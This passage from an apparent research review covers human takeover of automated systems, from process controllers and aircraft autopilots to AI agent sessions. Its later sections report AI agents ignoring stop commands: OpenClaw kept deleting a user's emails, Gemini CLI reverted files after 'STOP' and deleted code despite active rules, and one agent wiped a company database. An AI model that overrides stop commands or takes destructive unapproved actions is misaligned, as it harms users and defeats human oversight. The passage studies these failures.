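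Tracking prevents this. While the operator is in control, the controller continually adjusts I so that its calculated output equals the actual valve position. In this case I must be 30 − 2 × 5 = 20. When the operator switches back, the valve is still at 30%, and the controller corrects the temperature from there. If the tank is still at 75°C a minute later, I has risen to 21 and the valve opens to 31%.

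Some controllers move I gradually towards the right value, instead of setting it directly, by adding a correction proportional to the gap between the actual and calculated outputs. If the correction is ten times as strong as the effect of the error on I, the two balance when the gap is 0.5 percentage points. The operator would hardly notice a jump of that size.

Engineers call the result bumpless transfer. It depends on the controller's configuration. Rockwell Automation's manual page *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that, when it runs without the running total, can track the manual output by adjusting a fixed offset instead. A single setting turns this tracking off, and the transfer is then no longer bumpless.

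A smooth transfer can still surprise the operator. In a question published by ISA Interchange, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky describes two definitions of bumpless transfer that he has seen in his company's plants. Under the more common one, the target changes to match the current measurement when the operator switches the controller back to automatic. In the tank example, the controller would then hold 75°C. An operator who expected it to return to 80°C would see no sudden movement to suggest that anything was wrong.

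### The light at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, began with a routine fault in the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened automatically. About ten seconds later the control system cut the power that held the valve open, which should have closed it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water continued to escape.

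A light in the control room went out when the power to the valve went off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only the command, not the valve's position. It took them more than two hours to realise that the valve was open and stop the leak by closing another valve.

The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it reached 285°F, and under the plant's emergency procedure, a temperature above 200°F was a sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the operators had become used to high readings and discounted this one.

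The operators also took over from automation that was doing the right thing. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started forcing water into the reactor. An instrument indicated that the system was becoming too full, so within a few minutes the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The reactor core partly melted. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

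The operators were mistaken about the condition of the plant, not about who was in charge, since they knew they had taken control of the pumps. The light reinforced their mistake. A light wired to a position sensor would have been better evidence, although a sensor can also fail. ISA-88's distinction between holding and held has the same weakness if the software marks a valve as closed after sending the command, without checking that the valve moved.

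### How long operators need

Operators who leave more of the work to automation seem likely to have more trouble when they have to step in. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 when they combined the results of 18 experiments, most of which used simplified laboratory tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Professional crews train for failures and share the work, which may protect them. The problem may therefore be smaller for experts than the laboratory result suggests, but that result could still apply to people who use automation without training, as most users of AI agents do.

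*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises three studies relevant to taking over ships from a remote control room. Experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggested that operators would need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A survey about conventional merchant ships put the time needed to respond and understand the situation in the range of minutes, including the walk to the controls. In the third study, operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and how well the takeover went also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

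Christensen and colleagues conclude that a ship should give its operator more time to take over. Their prototype selects one cautious manoeuvre, or holds the ship in place, until the operator takes the joystick. A ship can often wait safely this way, but a reactor that is generating heat may not be able to.

### Two seconds to grab the wheel

Researchers have measured takeover times far more often in cars than in plants. In a typical experiment, a driver sits in a simulator, often watching a video or using a phone, while the car drives itself. The car then signals the driver to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, and responded faster if the situation was urgent or they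 had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

Urgency explains part of this range. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in a non-emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A short average from emergency tests therefore shows how fast people can react when they must, rather than how long they would choose to take. A designer who allowed only the average time would also give slower drivers too little.

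Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that this first input is an incomplete measure of readiness, because looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates. Two experiments give an idea of the difference:

- Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.
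- Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people short videos of motorway traffic in 2017, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore not drive normally for another half minute, and may know where the other cars are before knowing how fast they are moving. Lu's participants only watched videos, so their results are better evidence of how quickly people absorb a scene than of how well they would drive in it.

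Asking drivers whether they are ready doesn't confirm that they understand the situation. Feng imagines a car approaching roadworks that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready," but may only be complying with the request. Asking which lane is open would be more informative, but answering would take time and attention while the car kept moving.

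These times probably don't transfer directly to AI agents. Drivers mostly need to understand the last few seconds of traffic, and they can see much of what they need on the road ahead. The shop owner has to catch up on a session that may have lasted an hour, and the current page may show little of what happened before. But the owner can often take several minutes to read, as long as nothing harmful is still running.

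### Drivers who have switched the steering off

Some takeovers happen by accident. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A driver who turns the wheel firmly enough switches off Autosteer, but on many of these cars the cruise control could stay on. The driver then had to steer while the car still controlled the speed.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It identified 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. About two million Teslas had already been recalled in December 2023, partly because of the risk that drivers would not notice that Autosteer was off.

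We can't tell from these figures how common the mistake is, because nobody counts how often drivers notice in time. Nor can we tell from crash data what each driver believed, and some may have known that Autosteer was off and lost control anyway. But the sequence resembles Degani's experience with cruise control, with the roles reversed. A driver who nudges the wheel may think the car is still steering after Autosteer has turned off. Byrnes and Sturton's formal analysis of cruise control covered speed and following distance, so they could not have found confusion about steering.

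Knowing the mode may still not be enough to predict what the car will do. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The owners had worked out their own theories about what the software could detect. One had seen the car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another believed the car would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones. The owners used these theories to decide when to drive themselves, but had no way to check them. The sample is small and mostly male, so it shows how some drivers reason but can't be used to estimate how many are mistaken.

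### Unfinished actions and old information

Rushby's model of the MD-88 treats every event as complete the moment it happens, so it cannot represent a valve that is still closing or a script that is halfway through a catalogue. To model these, an analyst needs intermediate states, such as "holding", and separate events for sending a command and completing it. Without them, a search of the model could not find the mistake the operators made at Three Mile Island.

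After a takeover, the machine's information can be outdated, not just the person's, and this can cause trouble even when the person's is accurate. In the tank example, the operator knows which mode the controller is in and why the temperature is low. The valve still jumps when the operator switches back, because the running total includes the operator's deliberate change as an error to correct.

Tracking solves this for the tank because one number, the valve position, reflects everything the operator did, and the controller can read it at any time. An agent has no equivalent number. The shop owner's corrections are scattered over a dozen product pages, and the agent's history may still list the old prices. The Operator agent had the same problem because its privacy protection during takeovers left it without a record of what the user had typed.

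## Do the formal predictions match what operators do?

A mismatch found by a formal search is a prediction that some operators will misread a particular design in a particular situation. The easiest test is whether the search reproduces a surprise operators have already reported. A harder test is whether it finds a new one that operators later experience, and the hardest is whether it predicts how often they will make the mistake.

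The analyses of the MD-88, the 737 and the A320 pass only the first test. The searches of the Boeing 777 prototype and of Leveson and Palmer's remedy did find something new, but neither study showed a pilot making the mistake it predicted.

### One incident, two methods

In 1994, an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline Tarom was approaching Paris when a speed protection feature like the one in the A320 example automatically switched the autopilot from holding a set vertical speed to climbing. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, used this incident to combine two ways of looking for automation surprises. Their simulation represents the pilot and the automation as separate pieces of software and calculates both the aircraft's continuous motion and sudden events such as mode changes.

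Model checking and simulation make up for each other's weaknesses. A model checker covers every sequence of events its model allows, but the model has to simplify the physics of flight. A simulation can include more of the physics, but it covers only the scenarios someone chooses to run.

*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), the journal version of the study, reports that both methods found the Tarom surprise. The simulation also found other surprises that the same speed protection could cause. Model checking is more exhaustive, but it can't find a surprise that depends on details missing from its model. Because the pilot in the simulation was software, the other surprises are predictions that still need testing on people.

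### Three predictions and ten pilots

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) came closest to testing predictions made in advance, in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*. They designed an autopilot, searched the design for likely conflicts with its pilot, and then tested it with ten pilots in a simulator.

A Petri net is a diagram in which transitions move tokens between places. A transition can happen only if every place it draws from has a token. Pizziol and colleagues used one token for the autopilot's actual mode and another for the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. Both tokens move when the pilot changes the mode, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes it and the pilot doesn't notice. A later transition that needs both tokens in the old mode can then never happen, and a computer can search for transitions that get stuck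 this way.

The analysis identified three automatic mode changes as potential conflicts. The pilots then flew a 15-minute scenario that was meant to trigger all three:

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed a problem | Handled it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid going too fast, after the pilot had levelled off to stay below another aircraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just before reaching its target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
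| Levelled off in the middle of a descent because the speed was too high | 9 | 8 | 1 |

All ten pilots knew the experiment was about unusual situations. They had also practised the three situations tested during an hour of training and explained the autopilot's logic aloud, so their mistakes were not solely due to a lack of instruction. After the interrupted descent, only one pilot said he had understood what happened. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although it was working as designed. This lends some support to De Boer and Dekker's assumption that many of the malfunctions in the Dutch survey were really misunderstandings.

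The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. Pizziol and colleagues based their autopilot on real ones and modelled kinds of behaviour already known to cause trouble. They counted a prediction as confirmed if only some pilots failed to resolve the conflict. They also didn't test whether pilots coped better with mode changes that the analysis had not flagged, so we don't know how well the analysis separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. The pilots' mistakes were real, but they happened in a simulator with an autopilot that no aircraft uses.

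The experiment also shows that the method is far from predicting error rates. The analysis treated all three conflicts alike, but seven of ten pilots coped with the disconnection and only one of nine coped with each of the other two. The pilots later explained part of the difference. They had been watching the altimeter closely as they neared their target altitude, so they saw the aircraft climb past it. During the earlier climb, they had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control.

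A search could account for such differences if it included probabilities. Bolton (2021) notes that most formal methods don't include them, but that newer forms of model checking can. The probability that a busy pilot misses a particular mode change would still have to come from observing pilots. So far, there is essentially no evidence that these methods can predict error rates.

### Objections to modelling the user

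Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby's method depends on assumptions about pilots' mental models, which differ between people and change over time. Rushby replies that a plausible mental model is enough to find designs that make mistakes likely. This seems right when the method finds a problem. If a reasonable reader of the manual would expect the aircraft to level off and it doesn't, the designer has good reason to change something, even if some pilots know better. The reply is weaker when the method finds nothing, since pilots with different beliefs might still be surprised.

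Pizziol and colleagues also make some assumptions of this kind. They model a pilot who knows the autopilot's full logic but misses certain changes, and the analyst has to decide which ones. For the unexpected climb, they assumed that pilots would overlook a red number on the main display, and most pilots did.

According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Crow and colleagues proposed relying less on guesswork by building mental models from questionnaires, then refining and checking them until they reached the smallest safe one.

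Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson raise a different objection. They doubt that removing mode confusion would prevent many accidents. The evidence from pilots partly supports them. About 90% of the surprises in the Dutch survey did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and the crew at Nagoya crashed even though the captain had noticed the first mode change at once. *InSight-R* (2025), a framework for assessing risks from interfaces, reports that a conflict between the designer's and the user's mental models doesn't always lead to an error, and that some errors come from fatigue, stress or inattention instead.

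But a hazard can be worth removing even if it rarely causes an accident. In the simulator, eight of the nine pilots who faced the unexpected climb failed to keep a safe distance from the traffic above. Whether that leads to a collision depends on where the other aircraft is, which an autopilot's designer can't control. Hourizi and Johnson's doubt is a good reason not to use the number of mismatches a search finds to estimate how many lives fixing them would save.

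Most of the formal models also leave out attention and memory. Rushby added a forgetful pilot to his, but that pilot's memory can fail at any moment, no matter how busy the pilot is or how familiar the fact is. A more useful model would specify which facts people tend to forget.

### How a condition drops out of memory

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to predict this for the Boeing 737. He wrote down 44 rules that determine when four of its vertical modes become armed, engaged or disengaged. The manual was incomplete and in places wrong, so he also consulted a maintenance manual, instructors and an engineer, and spent time in a simulator. This weakens the suggestion that analysts can take their mental model from the manual, because even an attentive reader would not have learned all the rules.

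Javaux distinguishes how often pilots encounter a rule from how often each condition in the rule is true when the rule applies. Pilots remember a rule poorly if they rarely encounter it. They also tend to forget a condition that is almost always true, because they can ignore it for years without being wrong.

The altitude hold button works only if the autopilot isn't following the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots press the button several times on a normal flight, nearly always when the autopilot isn't following the beam, and they remember that pressing it holds the altitude. When air traffic control tells them to level off during the final approach, some press the button repeatedly and nothing happens.

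Javaux describes a second process, in which people learn a general pattern and apply it too widely. In several of the 737's modes, the autopilot levels off when it gets near the selected altitude. Pilots expect the same after an abandoned landing, although the rule then has two extra conditions:

| Situation | Actual rule | Rule that pilots tend to remember | Where the remembered rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
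| Holding the present altitude | The button works if the autopilot is not following the beam to the runway | The button works | On final approach, the button does nothing |
| Levelling off after an abandoned landing with both autopilots engaged | The autopilot levels off if the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began, and the stabiliser is in a suitable position | The autopilot levels off at the target | If either condition is false, the aircraft keeps climbing |

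Both processes encourage the mistake in the second row. Pilots seldom abandon a landing, and when they do, the extra conditions are usually true.

To derive a mental model for Rushby's kind of search, an analyst can list the actual rules, estimate the two frequencies, then delete conditions that are almost always true and replace rare rules with the general pattern they resemble. The resulting model is less arbitrary, and it predicts that experienced users will be wrong mainly in unusual situations, which is what Sarter and Woods found.

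The same reasoning could apply to the shop owner. If the agent usually has nothing running in the background when the owner clicks "Take over", the click will usually stop all its work. After a few weeks, the owner may remember only that the button stops the agent.

Javaux reports that his account explained most, if not all, of the difficulties that instructors and earlier studies had described. That is weak evidence, because he developed the account to explain such difficulties. He also predicted several gaps in pilots' knowledge that nobody had reported to him, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed them. These are probably the best examples of new predictions about an aircraft in service. But Javaux called his results preliminary, and his frequency estimates also came from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew ordinary routes. He planned to test the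 predictions with questionnaires and simulator experiments.

Javaux also tried to calculate how hard each rule is to use, based on the average number of conditions a pilot has to check. A rule with three conditions that must all be true scored 1.75 (1 + ½ + ¼), assuming each condition is as likely to be true as false and the pilot stops at the first false one. The three rules with the highest scores all involved leaving the approach mode, which the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had found difficult. But he concluded that the score had limited value for predicting performance, because it doesn't indicate what kind of mistake pilots will make.

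### Beliefs that are partly right

The mental models described so far contain only definite beliefs, but a driver may be fairly sure that the car is in neutral while half suspecting that it is in reverse. Fuzzy mental models represent this by giving each possible state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. These degrees are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. In *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic*, Cui (2024) credits the idea to work by Matthew Bolton and two colleagues in 2022 and applies it to a gear lever that Fiat Chrysler introduced in the mid-2010s.

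The gear lever returned to the centre after every shift, so its position did not indicate the gear. The gears ran in the order park, reverse, neutral, drive, and pushing the lever up shifted towards park. A driver in neutral who pushed it up once, expecting park, ended up in reverse. Confusion about the gear led to many accidents and a recall of more than 1.1 million vehicles.

In Cui's model, the driver can also be vague about the push itself. A single push up counts as one step to degree 0.9, as two steps to degree 0.2, and as one step down to degree 0.2. Suppose the car is in neutral, and the driver believes this to degree 0.7 but also believes to degree 0.6 that it is in reverse. Multiplying the degrees gives the strength of each route to a new belief:

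| Where the driver thinks the car was | What the driver thinks the push did | Resulting belief | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.7) | One step up (0.9) | Reverse | 0.63 |
| Neutral (0.7) | Two steps up (0.2) | Park | 0.14 |
| Reverse (0.6) | One step up (0.9) | Park | 0.54 |
| Reverse (0.6) | Two steps up (0.2) | Park, where the gears end | 0.12 |

The routes that involve a step down lead to neutral or drive, so they don't affect the comparison. Cui combines several routes to the same belief by multiplying what each leaves over and subtracting the result from 1. For park this gives

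1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.65.

Before the push, the driver's strongest belief was correct. Afterwards, the car was in reverse, but the driver's belief that it was in park (0.65) was slightly stronger than the belief that it was in reverse (0.63). In a model with only definite beliefs, the driver's belief would have changed from neutral to reverse along with the car, and the model would not have detected the mismatch.

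*Designing Safe and Robust Human-machine Interactions with Fuzzy Mental Models* (Bolton, Kang and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of confusion. In a dominant error state, the operator's strongest belief is wrong. In the other two, either several beliefs exceed a chosen threshold or none does. Bredereke and Lankenau might call some of these cases uncertainty rather than confusion, because a driver who can't decide between park and reverse may check before letting go of the brake.

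The results depend heavily on Cui's values, which are illustrative and don't come from measurements of drivers. If the driver's initial belief in reverse were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the belief in park would end at 0.57 and the strongest belief would be correct. The analysis also runs 1,000 random sequences of ten steps, which takes 25 seconds, and does not search every possibility. It found the mistake of expecting park after one push from neutral, but this problem was already known.

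Bolton and colleagues list measuring people's fuzzy models, checking them automatically and repairing designs as research tasks. In February 2026, the project's page on the website of CMU SODA, a Carnegie Mellon University group, listed no publications, and no results from 2025 or 2026 seem to have appeared elsewhere. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* offers a probabilistic alternative for semi-automated cars. Its hidden Markov model estimates the driver's belief about the mode, which can't be observed directly, from a series of observations.

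### Catching the mismatch while it happens

A monitoring program could also check for confusion during a flight, using evidence of what the particular pilot is trying to do. Lyu's Purdue University master's thesis, *Flight deck human-automation mode confusion detection using a generalized fuzzy hidden Markov model*, describes a program that compares the pilot's intent with the automation's and reports mode confusion if they differ. The program infers the pilot's intent by comparing the target the pilot has set with the aircraft's current state. It infers the automation's intent with a fuzzy version of a hidden Markov model, whose settings it learns by grouping similar flight data.

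In the 737 that climbed past 27,000 feet, for example, the first officer had selected a lower altitude, so he evidently wanted to descend. A program that compared his selection with the continuing climb might have raised an alarm within seconds, long before the controller's question alerted the crew.

However, a pilot's settings don't always reveal what the pilot wants. At Strasbourg, the crew had entered 3.3 and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, so a program that compared the descent with the entered target would have found no mismatch. In the A320 example, the pilots had set the altitude dial for a possible go-around, so a program that relied on the dial would infer that they wanted to climb. In both the A320 and the 737 examples, instructions from air traffic control would be better evidence of what the pilots wanted.

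Another possible clue is how the pilot handles the controls. In *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015) found that confused pilots made control inputs that opposed the automation. They concluded that establishing a generally accepted marker of confusion would take more experiments. Opposing the automation also isn't proof of confusion. The pilot at Tahiti held the throttle levers back because he could feel them moving and wanted them to stop.

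Lyu reports validating both the intent inference and the detection method on flight data, but the thesis abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The Purdue group has since worked on several related methods, including one that applies formal verification to intents. Its page *Human-Machine Interaction (HMI) Issues* lists them without validation figures.

The false-alarm rate matters a lot because real surprises are rare. Suppose a pilot flies 600 hours a year and has three surprises, the typical number in the Dutch survey. A program that caught all three but gave one false alarm every 50 hours would produce 12 false alarms a year, or four for every real surprise. Pilots might learn to discount its alarms, as the operators at Three Mile Island discounted the hot pipe.

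## What goes wrong when people step into agent sessions today?

Nobody seems to have repeated Pizziol and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, which would mean predicting where people will misread a session and then watching them take it over. The available evidence comes from usage statistics, user studies and public complaints, and most of it concerns people who stopped an agent, approved its actions or resumed an interrupted task. But one study observed people taking control of a web browser from an agent and handing it back.

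### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it asks the developer to approve these actions first. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests without looking at them closely. Developers can also let the agent act without asking.

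Anthropic has studied how this choice changes as users gain experience. A blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), gives the main figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could do everything without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | 9% |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. According to gu-log, both figures rise because people change how they supervise. Beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it if something looks wrong. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stresses instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still leave the agent alone in about nine out of ten turns.

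Because of this change, experienced users are less likely to step in at a prompt, while the agent is waiting, so they may more often interrupt it unprompted, which is riskier. The figures don't show whether any commands kept running after an interruption, or what users believed about those commands.

### Taking over a web browser

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks with CowPilot, an agent that works in the user's own Chrome browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and chose the other ten. CowPilot highlights each action before carrying it out. The user can let it proceed, pause it, or take over and hand back control later.

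On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user took 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. Huq and colleagues report a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages work out to only about 500.

The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether the agent resumed afterwards. A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups:

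| Group | When they stepped in | How often they handed back control |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Little or nothing to hand back |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Seldom: they tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Usually |

Huq and colleagues describe the groups' handback rates only as low, medium or high. They count a handback whenever the agent takes at least one more step after the person has finished. This excludes cases where the person clicks the final button of a task, but includes cases where the agent goes on to undo the person's correction. The rates therefore show how people share the work, but not how well the handbacks went.

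People often took over because they saw the agent choose the wrong item, get stuck in a loop or fail to operate a drop-down menu. Others realised they had left something out of their instructions, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Some stopped the agent before anything went wrong because they had seen it make a mistake on an earlier attempt.

This is the best evidence here on live takeover, but it reveals little about mode confusion because the measures cover what people did, not what they thought the agent was still doing. CowPilot also avoids much of the shop owner's problem because it proposes one browser action at a time, which leaves little running in the background.

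Huq and colleagues also trained language models to predict when a user would step in. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The model caught about 22% of the interventions, and half of its warnings were false alarms. For now, designers should probably assume that a takeover can come at any point.

### Editing while the agent works

People can also change an agent's work without taking full control. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the design program Figma and asked ten professional designers to make web pages with it. The designer and the agent could edit the same canvas at the same time.

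After each cycle, the agent compared the canvas with its earlier state but could not tell its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes misinterpreted or reversed the designer's edits. The tank controller without tracking had a similar fault. Designers who ran into this problem avoided intervening while the agent was working and, in interviews afterwards, described what they would have liked to do.

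Son and colleagues then built a second agent, Cleo, which keeps separate records of what the user and the agent have done. It changes its plan only if the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used Cleo for two tasks each, and the researchers analysed 255 turns:

| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
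| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.73% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. Working at the same time as the agent included fixing details by hand, finishing a step it had not reached yet, and copying a half-finished section to develop separately.

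In interviews, the designers said they tended to stop the agent when they weren't sure how else to intervene. When they had no clear idea of what the agent could do, many kept watching even after seeing a reason to step in.

Cleo's separate records may not be the only reason the designers intervened more freely, since the two studies used different tasks and procedures. But the reversed edits in the first study are direct evidence that an agent can undo a person's work because it has no record of who did it. The shop owner could lose a corrected price this way even if no script is running.

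### Stop commands that fail

When something goes badly wrong, most people just want the agent to stop. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 overlapping categories. Three of these are especially relevant to stepping in:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Incidents in which the agent was largely acting on its own |
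|---|---|---|
| The user could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |
| The user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent, override it or bring in a human did not restore control | 42 | 17 |

In an incident from the first row, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In an incident from the second row, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds.

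The third row includes a case in which the user knew what was happening. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment was watching an agent called OpenClaw when it began deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to shut down the program from her computer, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

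She needed a stop command that worked. She could already see the deletions, so a more detailed display of the agent's actions would not have helped her. A stop command can fail because it never reaches the agent, or because the language model receives it and continues anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the model weighs against its other instructions. They found that people who regained control generally did so by some other means. In one case, police had to enter a flat in Germany to unplug an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2 am.

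Not all of the 42 failures are relevant to agents that carry out long tasks. In 25, a person was involved at every step. Most of these were conversations, such as those in which the Replika chatbot continued its sexual advances after users had rejected them. The databases contain only incidents that became public, and a random check suggested that the researchers' search had missed about 230 relevant ones. Incident reports rarely record consistently whether an agent was working in the background or what it needed approval for, so we can't tell how many of these failures involved pending actions.

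### Thirty breakdowns in coding agents

Programmers often report problems in more detail than journalists do, sometimes with logs and settings attached. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 OpenAI's Codex and four Google's Gemini CLI. The cases Yan describes concern stopping, approving and resuming, not direct takeover.

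When Gemini CLI began making edits that its user had not requested, the user typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then undid its changes by running a command that restored the files to an earlier version, without checking whether they contained unsaved work. The user presumably wanted it to do nothing more. A typed message only steers the agent, so the model still chose what to do next. The only source for this episode is the user's own account.

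Another episode involved a version of Codex that runs as a service for other programs. One part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. The error message prompted the user to try again, which created duplicate work. The shop owner could make the same mistake by placing an order again after a page failed to load.

Across the 30 episodes, the user's intervention fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five, and the outcome is unknown in three. In several cases, users regained control only briefly because they had dealt with the symptom, not the cause. For example, a Codex user reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", but the logs contain 15 identical shutdowns.

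None of the users reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine noticed during it, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after it had done damage. Yan's selection rules partly explain this, because a report qualified only if it described something the agent did, or a change in its control state, with real consequences. A user who spotted a dangerous command in advance and refused it would have had nothing to report.

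Yan chose the episodes because they were well documented, so the counts don't show how often such failures happen. Yan made decisions on 106 of 1,161 candidate reports and included 28, and new kinds of technical fault were still turning up when the search ended. One person coded all the episodes, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and did not do a planned consistency check. Yan points to larger studies for breadth, including one by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues that examines 20,574 coding sessions to see how misalignment between developers and agents arises and gets resolved.

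### Controls that cover less than they seem to

In each episode, Yan compared the limit that the user was relying on with what the software actually enforced. The differences fell into four kinds:

| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Claude Code loaded a folder's safety rules only when it opened files with one particular tool, so edits made through other commands bypassed them |
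| Unseen capability: the user did not know that the agent or its tools could do something | 5 | The email address that a user had signed in with ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| Soft instruction treated as hard: the user relied on a written request as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked Gemini CLI to show old notes before deleting them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
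| Broken hard control: the user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, then deleted a branch of the user's code twice |

More reliable controls would have directly helped in only three of these episodes. In the largest group, users misunderstood something that worked as its developers intended, much like the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' study who blamed a fault in the autopilot. Yan therefore recommends that interfaces show what each permission covers, what a stop has achieved and which state a recovery restores.

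Some episodes closely fit the definition of mode confusion. One user switched on a "demo mode" to share a screen, and it silently turned off the project's permissions and the user's own automatic checks. They stayed off for three days, during which the tool's diagnostic showed no problem. Leveson's group would call this an unintended side effect.

The opposite mistake happened in Codex's desktop app. Users had selected full access and turned off approval requests, but the app still would not delete files they had explicitly told it to delete. A hidden policy for each task overrode the setting on the screen, and without approval requests, the users had no way to allow the deletion. In both cases, the cause was ordinary software rather than the language model, so a formal model could in principle include it.

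### Which history is real?

Several other Codex users resumed an interrupted task and saw the conversation jump back to an older point. Their later work was still in a file on disk but missing from the screen, so they risked repeating it.

Users who reported the problem traced its cause, and Yan confirmed it in the source code. Codex had saved a usage figure as 82.0, and the code that loaded old sessions could not read decimals in that field. It skipped the entry, then reused a record number already in use, and the displayed history stopped advancing. The developers merged a fix on 2 September 2026, but it doesn't repair histories that are already stuck, so affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

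These users believed what the screen showed, but it was wrong, so paying closer attention to it would not have helped.

In a related case, a user finished a task after an unexpected shutdown, but two restarts later the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it, because the agent might have repeated a step that had real effects. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, the user was uncertain rather than confused. The uncertainty probably prevented further damage, but it also left the user unable to continue the session safely.

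### Watching an agent work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well people supervise OpenAI's Operator on websites designed to manipulate users. They built 16 web pages, each with one deceptive feature, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight.

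The participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause or skip, so nobody took control of a running agent. The results were mixed:

| Deceptive feature | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
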